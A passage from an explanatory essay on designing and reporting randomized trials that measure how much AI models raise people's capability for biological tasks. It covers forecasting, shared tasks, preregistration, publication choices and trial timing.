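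The regression can't yet predict uplift from benchmark scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears three times in the paper's table of past evaluations, with uplift ratios of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32. The regression would predict the same uplift each time, because a model has only one set of benchmark scores and the formula has no term for differences in the task, the participants or the grading.

The table also includes too few models. Seven of its nine ratios come from four versions of Claude. A regression with four benchmarks could match the average ratio for each of those versions exactly, even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with biology, and still fail to predict the ratio for the next model.

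More trials would help, but Luca Righetti notes in his essay for METR that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across different subjects. When scores rise together, a regression can't identify which ability makes people more capable. The forecast may be accurate until a developer releases a model that is unusually strong in one area, which is when a warning would be most useful. A new flagship model is also likely to be more capable than any model in the earlier trials, so the forecast has to extend beyond the data.

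Testing several models on one task would be a better start. For recreating a virus, the table lists ratios of 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Three points are far too few for a regression, but the task is the same, so it doesn't explain the differences. Researchers could add results on this task as new models come out, and check how accurate the forecasts are before anyone relies on them.

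If developers use such forecasts, they should compare the top of the forecast range with the limit. For example, if past forecasts were often wrong by a factor of 1.5, the real ratio could easily be 3 when the forecast is 2, which would exceed a limit of 2.8.

### Shared tasks and frozen models

Several proposed remedies would also supply the data needed for a regression. With a shared task library, two trials could use the same task and scoring, which would make a difference in uplift much easier to interpret. However, a library can become less useful over time, because answers may leak into a model's training data or onto websites, and developers could tune their models or safeguards to the tasks. A library would need a private reserve of tasks, as well as a few that never change so that researchers can compare results over time.

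Frozen model versions would keep the AI from changing during a trial, and researchers could use an old model as a baseline years later. Paskov and colleagues want developers to label the whole configuration, including filters and tools, because a change to any part of it can affect the result. Developers would also have to protect the frozen copies, particularly any without safeguards, so researchers would probably have to access them through a secure research environment.

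Staged rollouts, in which a company gives a new product to some users before others, are cheaper. If the order depends on something like server capacity, researchers can compare the two groups almost as if they had assigned users at random. This could work well for measuring effects on productivity, and perhaps on common harms such as fraud. It is a poor way to study biological weapons, because attacks are so rare that researchers would probably see no difference between the groups even with millions of users. The company would also have to release the model to find out whether it was dangerous. A staged rollout of new safeguards might be more informative, because researchers could compare how often people in each group got past the safeguards.

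### Registering plans and reporting results

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that government AI safety institutes run a secure preregistration system, in which researchers file their plans before collecting data. Independent reviewers would check the methods, and only authorised people could read the plans. This would prevent a developer from choosing the outcome measure or the analysis after seeing the results. The system would be more useful for release decisions if developers also had to register how they would respond to each possible result, including what counts as "close enough" to a threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues also want regulators to set explicit limits, such as an uplift ratio that triggers a mandatory review. Ratios from different rubrics aren't comparable, so it is too early for a single limit, but a regulator could set one for a specific task with fixed scoring.

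For reporting, the most complete proposal is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, in which Gipiškis and colleagues set out 33 guidelines. They describe four levels of openness:

1. researchers disclose what they did;
2. they share the data, code and other materials;
3. an independent party verifies them;
4. other teams repeat the analysis, try different analyses and run the study again with new participants.

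They argue that researchers should make stronger causal claims only as outsiders become able to check more of the work. They cite evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that 74% of reanalyses reach the same qualitative conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely match its numbers. Such numerical differences are a particular problem for a numerical threshold, since a small change in the estimate can move a model across it.

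The guidelines are demanding, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Gipiškis and colleagues oppose a lighter version, because a strength in one part of a study doesn't make up for a gap in another. But a developer with ten participants per group is unlikely to adopt all 33 guidelines soon. A requirement to report sample sizes, all group scores and margins of uncertainty in every system card would add very little work and fill many of the gaps in the table of past evaluations.

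### What researchers can safely publish

Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold details. A transcript could show an attacker which questions worked, and a grading rubric for a dangerous task could serve as a checklist. But publishing the number of participants, how long they worked, how the researchers assigned them to groups and the average scores wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Leaving these out mainly makes the result harder to criticise.

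One expert told Paskov and colleagues that advisory boards with security and scientific experts should help decide which details to publish. Other details could go to a smaller audience, such as government institutes or vetted researchers. Harmless proxy tasks make these decisions easier, because researchers can be open about a task that has no dangerous answer.

Private access is useful only if the reviewers who get it are independent and can say what they think. Anthropic says its external reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements with its risk reports. It also promises to disclose each redaction in the public version. But it guarantees a review only when a report omits important information and covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Crossing either weapons threshold isn't enough, though the Long-Term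 Benefit Trust can request a review. Reviewers also get the report around the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the company has decided.

### Slow trials and fast releases

Developers typically have between a few days and a few weeks from finishing a model to releasing it, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks, according to Righetti's essay for METR. He proposes running trials every six months rather than delaying every release for one. This would fit the schedule of Anthropic's risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each release.

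If a trial starts every six months and takes four months to produce results, a model released just after one trial begins would still wait about ten months for its own result. Righetti suggests that if decision-makers constantly needed evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models came out.

Righetti's proposal depends on decisions being reversible. If a trial finds that a closed model gives too much help, the developer can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Developers can't do that with open-weight models they have already released, so the case for waiting is much stronger there. Righetti also makes an exception when the stakes between trials are too high or the trials are too far apart.

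A reassuring trial shouldn't settle the matter either. The Active Site result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk, and Righetti thinks they were right to take it seriously. But he warns that trials may underestimate what people could do after more practice or with better tools. A future trial could also miss an important change. If the success rate on the core sequence rose by 15 percentage points from the control group's 6.6%, which is Righetti's example of a larger effect, a trial of the same size would have only about a 78% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test.

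Righetti therefore treats when to start building safeguards and when they must work reliably as separate questions. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A developer that starts only after a trial finds uplift will have to either delay its release or rely on safeguards it has hardly tested. Starting early also gives the developer time to make the safeguards block fewer legitimate scientific questions, which will matter more as models become more useful to scientists.
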